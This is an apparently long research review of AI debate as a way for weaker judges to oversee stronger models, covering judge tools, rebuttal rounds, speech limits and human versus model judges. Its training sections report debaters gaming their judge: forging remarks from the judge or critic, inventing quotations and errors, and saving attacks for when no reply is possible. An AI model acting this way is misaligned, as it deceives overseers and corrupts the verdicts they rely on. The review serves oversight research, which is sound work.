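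In their training experiments, Kenton and colleagues used a form of grading by asking the judge for eight independent verdicts and averaging them. If six favoured the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The experiments didn't compare the averaged verdicts with a single verdict, so they don't show whether grading improved the judge.

Grading did lead the critic to quibble about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether numbers should be real or complex, because this sometimes won it a few of the eight verdicts. It rarely won a majority this way, so a reward based on the majority verdict would usually have given it nothing for these complaints. A hesitant judge is more likely to reward quibbling, whatever its general capability. Grading also can't help a weak judge that is confidently wrong.

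### A critic that may agree

Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2024 letting both debaters argue for the same answer. In the proposer–critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may argue for the same answer as the proposer. With the critic's help, three of the five judges accepted fewer wrong answers than under consultancy.

When the critic agrees with a wrong answer, nobody argues for the truth, but the judge can still reject the answer because the verdict is about the answer, not about which debater won. Judges often followed the critic, though. Across three pairings of Qwen and gpt-oss models, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall was 0.78 to 0.90 when the critic was right and 0.47 to 0.56 when it was wrong. Part of the drop may be because the questions critics get wrong are also harder for the judge.

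A commenter objected that a critic free to agree is not really debating and that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The commenter argued that oversight research should test models that have an incentive to oppose each other. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial, and they have proposed a reward rule for training with it. Under this rule, one debater gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if their answer is wrong.

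During training without known answers, "wrong" would have to mean that the judge rejected the answer. Suppose each gain or loss is one point. Let *d* be the probability that the judge sides with the critic's objection, and *r* the probability that the judge rejects an answer both debaters support. Objecting earns the critic 2*d* − 1 on average and agreeing earns −*r*, so it should object when

*d* > (1 − *r*) / 2.

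If the judge never rejects an agreed answer, the critic should object only when it expects to persuade the judge more than half the time. If the judge rejects 40% of agreed answers that are wrong, objecting to a wrong answer is worthwhile with a 30% chance of success. A judge that checks agreed answers therefore gives the critic more reason to report errors, but if it also rejects many correct answers, the critic has more reason to make false objections.

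In the training experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the reward shaped the critic's behavior more than permission to agree did. They told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, but rewarded it for every verdict against the solution. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic told to attack every solution. In preliminary tests they also allowed draws, but this worked no better than training without a critic. They don't give enough detail to tell whether the draws were the cause.

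## What the judge can see and check

A judge needs evidence to choose a verdict, even when the right verdicts are available. Debate experiments use two basic set-ups. In one, the judge can't see the source text and relies on passages the debaters quote. In the other, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less skilled at using it.

The same question can be debated with or without hidden information. Kenton and colleagues did both with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions written by experts. When nothing is hidden, the judge has to understand the science. In the other version, only the debaters can read and quote an expert's explanation of the answer, so the judge may only need to read the right quoted sentence.

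### Better judgment or better retrieval

Debate has succeeded most clearly when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, but quotations from the text may explain most of that success. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo debaters give a GPT-4-Turbo judge only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater on the wrong side persuade it. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that checked quotations mattered more than argument in those debates. They add that people overseeing a far more capable system may not have a tool like the one that checked the quotations.

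Having an opponent still helped, because each debater looked for passages the other had left out. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In both settings, the main difficulty was getting the right passage in front of the judge. These debates show that two opposing debaters find more of the evidence than one consultant does, but they don't show that the judge reasoned better about it.

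Judges make different mistakes when they can see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. The wrong answers were correct proofs with some statements negated. In 11 of the 12 debates the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw in the wrong proof. The sample is small, but better retrieval could not have fixed those errors.

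Khan and colleagues had little success with debate when they hid nothing from the judge. With GPT-4 in every role, debate did worse than GPT-4 working alone on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2 did no better judging GPT-4 debaters than answering alone. Elasky and Nakasako overgeneralized from such work in their February 2026 post when they concluded that debate's advantage disappears once the judge has the full context. Elasky and colleagues later found gains on code and grid puzzles with everything visible.

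### What a valid mark shows

The quotation tool that Khan and colleagues built works in four steps.

1. A debater puts a passage between quotation tags.
2. A program removes the punctuation and capital letters from both the passage and the story.
3. The program searches the story for that exact run of words. It marks the quotation valid if it finds them and invalid if it doesn't. A quotation without tags gets no mark.
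4. The marks appear in the transcript, and the judge's instructions are to trust only valid quotations.

A valid mark shows only that the quoted words occur in the source in that order. Suppose the debate is about whether a captain betrayed his crew, and the story reads, "The guard believed the captain had betrayed them, but he was mistaken." A debater can quote "the captain had betrayed them" and get a valid mark. Because the program ignores punctuation, it would also accept a question from the story quoted as a statement.

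Even a fair quotation may be irrelevant, or may not support what the debater infers from it. A quoted line about the captain owning a pistol would be marked valid, but it wouldn't show that he betrayed anyone. In the liger puzzle, a debater could quote Rule 3 word for word, and the quotation would be marked valid even though the rule doesn't apply.

The tool also can't approve a sound conclusion that the source never states. In the same puzzle, Rule 1 implies that the beetle wants to see the bear, but no line states it. In 14% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the story only implied the correct answer, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. For example, no passage can prove that a character never mentions her brother. *The limits of AI safety via debate* points out the more general problem that debate assumes a claim breaks down into parts the judge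 can verify in a reasonable time.

Judges don't always use the marks as intended, either. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed quotations marked invalid, despite their instructions.

### When a few checks made judges worse

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026), a post about a small experiment, reports that a judge did worse when it could check facts for itself.

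The author had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, then generated 106 questions about them. Each question required combining several facts and left some room for dispute. One asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the state developed iron smelting while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The false answer was based mainly on the loss of imported tin and the cost of finding a substitute.

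Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, with three rounds per debate. One copy defended the true answer and the other defended the false one. The debaters could read the description of the continent, but the judge could not. The judge was either the same 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

Before giving a verdict, the judge could ask a limited number of questions of an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the description. Each question had to ask whether the description supported a factual assertion from the debate. The oracle replied "yes" if the description supported the assertion, "no" if it contradicted it, and "not addressed" if it did neither. The judge could not ask whether a fact was important or whether an argument was sound.

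The post reports how often the dishonest debater won, and the table shows this as judge accuracy. Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for the 20-query test, which is based on 39.

| Queries allowed | 70B judge correct (%) | 8B judge correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1 | 81.4 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 78.6 |
| 2 | 90.6 | 73.9 |
| 5 | 94.7 | 77.0 |
| 20 | 100.0 | not tested |

Both judges were least accurate with two queries, scoring 7.5 points lower than with none. To find out why, the author read debates that a judge had got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main failure modes.

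In one kind of error, the judge checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle said it was false. This kind accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. For instance, a judge asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The oracle replied "no", but it should have replied "not addressed", because the text said that the party had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The oracle treated a claim the text didn't address as false, and the closed-world assumption can mislead a judge of the board-game puzzles in the same way.

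In the other failure mode, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the oracle confirmed it, the judge wrongly concluded that this debater had the better case. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of this kind. In the blockade debate, for example, a judge might confirm that the state had lost its tin and decide that its economy must have weakened.

A little arithmetic shows why one confirmed fact should count for so little. Let *h* be the share of the honest debater's factual claims that are true, and *d* the share of the dishonest debater's. If the judge starts undecided and checks a random claim, the probability that its speaker is honest after a "yes" is

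*h* / (*h* + *d*).

If *h* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.8, a "yes" raises the probability from 50% to only 53%. A reliable "no" lowers it to 33%, but if the oracle also rejects one true claim in ten, a "no" lowers it only to 40%. These figures are invented, but a dishonest debater can easily keep *d* high by saying many true things that don't matter. A check is much more informative on a claim that the false answer depends on, because the dishonest debater's case fails if that claim is false.

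The experiment is weaker evidence against checking in general. Without queries, the 70B judge made only about six mistakes, so the oracle could have corrected those six verdicts but spoiled the 312 that were right. The larger judge's decline is unlikely to be chance, even if the three debates on each question count as one, but the smaller judge's decline could be chance on that cautious assumption. The perfect score with 20 queries is also weak evidence, because a judge that was right 94.7% of the time, as the 70B judge was with five queries, would have about a 12% chance of getting all 39 debates right.

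The author attributes the oracle's mistakes mostly to a design flaw and expects the reasoning error to become less common as judges improve. The results from the two judges fit that expectation, but one judge is almost nine times the size of the other and both come from the same family, so the experiment can't show how capable a judge needs to be.

### The opposite mistake

The 8B judge gave too much weight to a confirmed fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite mistake in *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning*, where it rejected sound arguments because a quotation was missing.

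Sonnet's caution was partly reasonable. A judge who can't see the rules can't tell whether an unquoted rule exists, and a debater could invent one. If Sonnet's instructions followed those of Khan and colleagues, they also told it to trust only valid quotations. But Sonnet was wrong to demand the same proof for a conclusion that followed from verified facts, which the tool could never have marked valid. Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to be more trusting, which helps when the debater is right but would also lead it to accept an invented rule.

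### Choosing a remedy for each judge

A judge like Sonnet needs separate tests for quotations and inferences. The designer could tell it to require a valid quotation for any fact or rule taken from the source, but to accept any conclusion that follows from those facts and rules. For formal puzzles, a program could also check the inferences. That check would also help a judge like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which saw every premise and still made logical errors.

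A judge like Llama 3 8B mainly needs help deciding what to check. The protocol could require it to state, before each query, how a "yes" and a "no" would change its verdict, and to pick another claim if neither would. A weak judge may not be able to do this. The debaters could choose instead, with each naming the opponent's claim that the oracle should check. An honest debater that has read the source should be able to identify the false claim that matters most. The post doesn't test either idea, and both depend on an oracle that can tell "no" from "not addressed".

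Letting the judge question the debaters, who unlike an oracle have a stake in the answer, looks less promising. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and that model judges did worse when a model asked them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested consultancy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and found that the consultant gained less from being honest when the judge could question it than when the judge only heard one argument. They attribute this to the exchange making the judge easier to manipulate.

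Tools can give the judge a source of answers that the debaters don't control. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for debates about mathematics and experimental data for debates about physics. In the gpt-oss debate where the critic and judge both misread the code, running the program on the critic's input of zero would have shown what the code actually does. The critic would still have been useful, because it had found the input worth trying.

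Researchers have often given tools to the debaters instead of the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate on 100 school mathematics problems and gave some debaters a calculator to widen the gap between debater and judge. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other method they tried, including consultancy. But the judge had no calculator, so the result doesn't show how one would affect the judge's performance. Kenton and colleagues leave tools and code execution for judges to future work.

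If the source is short enough, the simplest remedy is to show the judge all of it. Every judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, including the weak Gemma 7B, was more accurate after reading the article alone than after a debate about it. Their judges never had both the article and the debate, so it's unclear whether the debate would have added anything. When the source is too long for the judge to read, the tool could show the paragraph around each quotation. That would expose the misleading line about the captain, but it wouldn't reveal a passage that neither debater quoted.

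## Rounds, speech length and training against a fixed judge

A designer also decides how many rounds a debate has and how long each speech can be. When the debaters aren't being trained, rounds after the first critique have made little difference to verdicts. Those later rounds can matter more in training, where the debaters keep improving and the judge usually stays the same.

### Removing the rebuttals at test time

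Elasky and colleagues compared full proposer–critic debates with a short version that ended after the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with both versions on 94 to 99% of problems. Macro-F1 did not measurably differ, so the few changed verdicts roughly cancelled out.

Someone who needs one verdict per problem can therefore stop after a single critique. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this advice to training. Speeches that leave the verdict unchanged might still give a model more varied examples to learn from, and their experiments could not detect such a benefit.

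The type of task probably explains part of the result. One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong, and a critic that has found one can state it in its first message. Other disputes need a reply, as in the 2018 holiday debate, where the objection about the passport had a good answer. A judge who stopped at the objection would have chosen Alaska too soon.

Longer speeches from one side can make a weak judge worse. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested judges on answers from the small model Qwen3-8B, with and without the reasoning behind them, and with no opponent. The table shows results from two datasets, with the shares of correct answers calculated from the published error rates.

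| Judge | Correct answers in the dataset (%) | Accepted: without → with reasoning (%) | Judge accuracy: without → with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 57.8 → 88.0 | 58.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23 | 79.4 → 83.6 | 41.4 → 36.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94 | 74.0 → 99.0 | 75.2 → 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 92.6 → 94.4 | 91.0 → 92.4 |

Reading the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept nearly every answer, which greatly reduced its accuracy when most answers were wrong and improved it when most were right. GPT-4o hardly changed. Qwen3-32B also changed little, but only because it already accepted most answers without seeing any reasoning.

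### Training against a judge that never changes

Training uses the judge's verdicts as rewards to update the debaters. Most experiments freeze the judge, so a debater that finds a weakness in it can exploit that weakness in every later debate. The capability gap between the debaters and the judge also widens as the debaters improve, so a protocol that suits the models at first may not suit them later.

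The fullest test of this is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself.

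They named each version after the order of its speakers, with A for the proposer and B for the critic.

- In A, the proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- In AB, a critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
- In ABA, the proposer also answers the critic.

One model plays both proposer and critic under different instructions, and it can reason privately before each speech. The judge's averaged votes determine the proposer's reward, *r*, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. In ABA, the proposer receives the same *r* for its rebuttal as for its solution.

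| Version | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Judge reads the solution | 72.6 |
| AB | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7 |
| Comparison run | Program checks the known answer | 77.3 |

Training on known answers gives a rough upper limit, and debate closed about 45% of the distance to it:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The gain is only two points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The upper limit also comes from a single run, while A had three runs and AB had four.

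The results after the peak matter more, because on tasks without known answers a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's Matthews correlation with the truth declined steadily. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer.

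### How the proposer fooled the judge

The proposer in version A learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained these when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

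The instructions may have made the impersonation easier, because they described a debate between two named participants even in version A, where only one spoke. A forged remark from the missing critic would have fitted that description. Kenton and colleagues do not report a baseline that blocked this trick, so it is unclear how much of debate's advantage would remain against one.

When a critic was present, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

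Judge hacking also seems to spread easily across problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which hacking works could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

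Two attempts to help the judge without using a critic failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterwards.

Debate training was slower. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. In matches between debaters from different stages of training, the critic made clear progress only for roughly the first 25% of training, and the proposer for about the first 40%.

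A separate experiment showed that the critic could have learned more about which solutions were right. The researchers trained only the critic and used the known answers to reward it. It learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for the classification itself, but improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or its verdicts may have been too hard to change. In either case, even a capable critic is limited by which arguments this judge accepts.

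### An extra round for a weakened judge

Kenton and colleagues expected a judge that couldn't solve the problems to depend more on the debate. To test this, they turned off Flash Lite's reasoning and told it to answer in fewer than 50 words. The judge then stayed most reliable under ABA, less so under AB and least under A. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

In preliminary tests, the extra round did not help the unmodified judge, because its reliability was already holding up under AB. The weakened judge with ABA nearly matched the unmodified judge's accuracy with AB. Its verdicts were less reliable from the start but deteriorated at about the same rate as the unmodified judge's. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the initial reliability, although a less reliable judge also slows learning.

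The transcripts suggest that the rebuttal helped by letting the proposer answer the critic's bluffs. In AB, the critic facing the weakened judge mostly bluffed. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid objections were almost all about copying errors. The judge was easily swayed. In ABA, where the proposer could respond, the judge went back to examining the mathematics, though briefly.

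The debaters behaved no better in ABA. The critic's first speech was much the same, and the proposer replied with its own capital letters and accusations. The extra round let the judge compare two sides, but neither debater learned to argue honestly.

This test changed how much the judge could reason and write, but not what it knew. A smaller model with full reasoning might respond differently to a third speech, especially if it couldn't follow the mathematics in that speech. The result applies most directly to developers who shorten a judge's reasoning to save money.

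### Limits on speech length

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long speeches and soon won on almost every problem. The judge preferred longer critiques, regardless of quality. A proposer in that position learns little, because it gets almost the same low reward for right and wrong solutions.

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals, but not the solution, to 50, 100 or 150 words. The further a critique or rebuttal ran over the limit, the more they subtracted from the reward. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

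The researchers think that debate training leads to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players, at least with current models and protocols. But a 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. A weak judge may need the longer explanation most and also be the most easily swayed by length.

The right limit on speech length probably depends on the judge, but these runs compared limits using only one judge model. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a strong enough judge might allow longer arguments. The GPT-4o results above fit that idea, though no model was being trained to exploit GPT-4o.

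A stronger judge doesn't remove the problem once training begins. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't, in training without debate. Only the reasoning judges produced models that scored well with a separate, stronger judge. But those models earned their scores by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark graded by a model. Judges as strong as GPT-4.1 were vulnerable to these outputs.

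### When the critic learned to exploit the judge

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time and got a different result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the team tried two judges, Qwen3-30B itself and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

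Both judges increasingly rejected correct solutions, though the stronger one did so more gradually. The critic used harsh language to call sound solutions incomplete. In a four-speech version, where it spoke last, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and then condemned it when the proposer could no longer reply. These runs used a single random seed, so the exact curves could differ if the runs were repeated.

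The proposer was able to improve while the judge got worse because a proposer learns from the difference between its rewards for right and wrong answers, and that difference can remain even when the judge's accuracy falls.

| | Accepts correct solutions (%) | Accepts wrong solutions (%) | Judge accuracy (%) | Advantage of being correct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
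| After the critic learns to bluff | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

In this invented case, the judge is now right only half the time, but a correct solution still has the same advantage over a wrong one. Something similar may have happened when Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead their weakened judge. Later in training, the critic invented errors and the judge believed them, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. A developer who only wants better solutions might accept this, but not one who also relies on the verdicts or on the critic's honesty.

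Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The other team used an easier dataset, which its model had nearly mastered before training, both as solver and as judge. Kenton and colleagues think this is why that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Their own model still had much to learn in both roles. This explanation makes sense because a critic rewarded for rejections has few real errors to report when almost every solution is right.

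The limits on speeches may matter just as much. The other team let each speech run to 768 tokens, several times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed. When they set no limit, Kenton and colleagues also found that the critic dominated, even though their problems were hard. Neither team ran the other's problems under its own rules, so the two explanations have not been separated.

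### Choosing the best speech instead of training

Training runs are expensive, so the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment imitated them in 2026 by generating many speeches and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, the team drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then recorded the judge's probability that the solution was correct. A proposer "optimised" with a budget of *n* picks the highest-scoring of *n* random solutions. If *k* is a solution's rank from the bottom in a pool of *N*, its chance of selection is

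(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

In a pool of 50 solutions, the chance of drawing the top one rises from 2% with one draw to about 18% with ten. The critic is optimised the same way, except that it picks the critique that lowers the score most.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning. Selecting solutions that the judge favored lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Adding a critic reduced the harm from this selection on programming problems and on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step.

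Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and grid puzzles. On Lean proofs, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered the proposer's accuracy. The team also gave a proposer working alone enough extra thinking to match the length of a full debate. Debate still did better than the lone proposer on programming and grid puzzles, but not on the proofs.

Optimising the critic or the rebuttal added almost nothing overall. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stricter, so the experiment can't rule out a small benefit. Stronger critics helped on five programming problems because they could calculate an input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critic could find such an input, and choosing the most persuasive critique made the result worse.

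A persuasive counterexample may contain a mistake. In one of the team's examples, the problem asks how many random moves it takes on average to visit every point of a tree, and the wrong solution uses a simple formula. A weak critique left the judge 59% confident in the formula. A stronger critique used a tree with a centre and two neighbours as a counterexample. It gave 4 as the correct answer, where the formula gives 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

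The correct answer is 5. Visiting the first neighbour and returning takes two moves. From the centre, each attempt has an even chance of reaching the other neighbour, and each miss adds two moves, so reaching it takes three more moves on average. The formula was still wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but based it on a false calculation.

This method selects separately for each question, so it can't reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on another, such as impersonating the judge. That may explain an apparent conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who report that preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. A fixed critic might be good enough against ten draws from an ordinary model but fail against a model that has had thousands of training steps to find the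 critic's weaknesses.

### Earlier training experiments

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about short stories that the judge couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training. Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such rise.

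The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The debater's advantage therefore came from its access to the story, and training was unlikely to make it generally more capable than its judge. This is an easier case for a fixed judge than the one Kenton and colleagues studied.

The researchers also trained the judge before freezing it, using earlier human judgments so that its confidence better matched its accuracy. They did this because an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A talk about this line of work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the same reason and puts an earlier AI judge's rate of agreement with consultants at about 90%.

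*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also tested "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker sees the other's. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, which suggests that most of debate's benefit came from showing the judge both sides. The chance to reply added less, much as Elasky and colleagues later found with rebuttals. However, the judge's accuracy rose with the speakers' skill under debate but not under double consultancy.

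A designer can also keep training the judge. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a judge that learns from debates on questions with known answers, so that it can adapt to the debaters' habits. Arnesen and colleagues report that this early attempt did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. This kind of training also requires known answers, which are missing from the tasks where oversight matters most.

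Very small models may be unable to use a complicated protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. One copy, the prover, split a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gave each a probability, and the prover then chose which one to pursue until a stronger model could check it. In theory, honest provers should do well in this format against a well-calibrated estimator.

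In practice, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and how models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. This claim about scale is hard to establish because the experiment used only one small model. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

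### When another round is worth adding

Five results bear directly on what happens when the proposer can answer the critic.

| Source | Judge | Setting | Effect of the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Three judges that debate helped | Test time | None measurable |
| Kenton and colleagues | Flash Lite with reasoning | Training | None in preliminary tests |
| Kenton and colleagues | Flash Lite without reasoning | Training | More reliable judge, more accurate proposer |
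| Arcadia Alignment | One-word verdicts | Selection on programs and grids | More accurate proposer |
| Arcadia Alignment | One-word verdicts | Selection on Lean proofs | Less accurate proposer |

The first two judges checked arguments for themselves, so they could often spot a bad critique without the proposer's help. The others had little or no room to check anything, and on most tasks the rebuttal partly made up for this. This suggests adding a round when the judge does little checking of its own, whatever its capability tier.

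One result counts against that explanation. When the Arcadia team let its judge reason on programming problems, the proposer working alone became more accurate, but the results with critiques and rebuttals barely changed. The rebuttal must therefore have added something the judge's own reasoning did not, perhaps because Sonnet 4.6 was much better at programming than the judge.

Testing rebuttals before training may underestimate how useful they will become. A critic that has never trained against the judge has had no reward for bluffing, and the critics that Elasky and colleagues tested rarely objected to correct answers. Adversarial training rewards a false objection as much as a true one if the judge believes it, so rebuttals then have more false objections to correct.

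The last speaker has an advantage with an easily swayed judge. In ABA, the proposer speaks last and could expose a bluff, while in the four-speech version the critic could save its attack for the end. AB and ABA differ in both the number of speeches and the last speaker, so these experiments can't separate the two effects. Having both sides give their final statements at the same time would remove the advantage.

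The Lean result shows the limit of adding speeches. Judging a proof requires knowing exactly what each command does, and a judge who doesn't may believe whoever spoke last. Running the proof checker would settle the dispute better than another round.

Several independent critiques may also be a better use of the same budget. In a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment experiment, its author reports that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques considerably improved the selected solutions. Picking the harshest critique added little more, except on programming problems when a rebuttal was included.

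## Choosing the judge: people, models and panels

Most experiments so far have used a single model as the judge, because models are cheap and can give thousands of verdicts during training. A designer could also use a human judge or combine several judges in a panel. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people judged more accurately than models in every format tested. Newer evidence is harder to interpret, partly because newer models can often answer the question correctly without the debate.

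### What debate did for people

Carro and colleagues compared people with models in a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technologies that few people know well. They tied each pair to a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is unlikely to accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds.

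The study used 507 human judgments in five experiments, so each result comes from far fewer than that. People first gave their broader belief, then picked one of the two statements and rated their confidence. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with the correct broader belief. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published shares.

| Format | People | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) |
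|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 35 | 11 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 41 | 44 |

People who heard a single consultant often changed their minds, but did so about as often when they had been right as when they had been wrong. Their average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. People who read a debate changed their minds less often, and mostly toward the correct answer (*p* = 0.028).

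This is good evidence that debate corrects mistakes, but it doesn't show that people became reliable judges. They started below 50%, and guessing would produce a final score of at least 57.6% about 9% of the time. Those who started with the wrong broader belief rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong at the end.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same technology. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly better than guessing. The experiment was too small to show whether the benefit carries over to related questions.

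### Why the models' results varied

The researchers gave the same debates to model judges. These are the results when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |
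| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < 0.01 |

In Carro and colleagues' study, debate removed 37% of the errors GPT-5.2 started with and 28% of those people started with. By this measure, GPT-5.2 benefited at least as much as people did, although the paper concludes that debate helps people but not weaker models. The models had less room to improve, probably because their training data included many of the facts, which left them less to learn from the debaters.

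Gemma 3 4B had plenty of errors to correct and ended near the level of guessing, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its result. It isn't clear that debate caused Sonnet 4's decline, because its accuracy fell slightly more with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. On this view, Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters and the small open models were too far behind. But Gemini 3 Flash could answer more of the questions than Sonnet 4 and lost nothing, while people, who presumably had the largest gap, gained. The "capability inversion" reported for 2024 models doesn't appear here either, since the weakest judge in the table lost the most.

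To make the models more like the human participants, the researchers also told them to hold either the correct or the incorrect broader belief. This changed which models benefited. When assigned the wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Debate made Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was right and less accurate when that belief was wrong.

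These results are hard to compare with people's, because the people held their mistaken beliefs and the models were only assigned theirs. The prompt told a model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to its answer may have been unpersuaded, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective. The team also tried to instil a belief in three small open models by changing their internal activity, and debate didn't significantly improve any of them.

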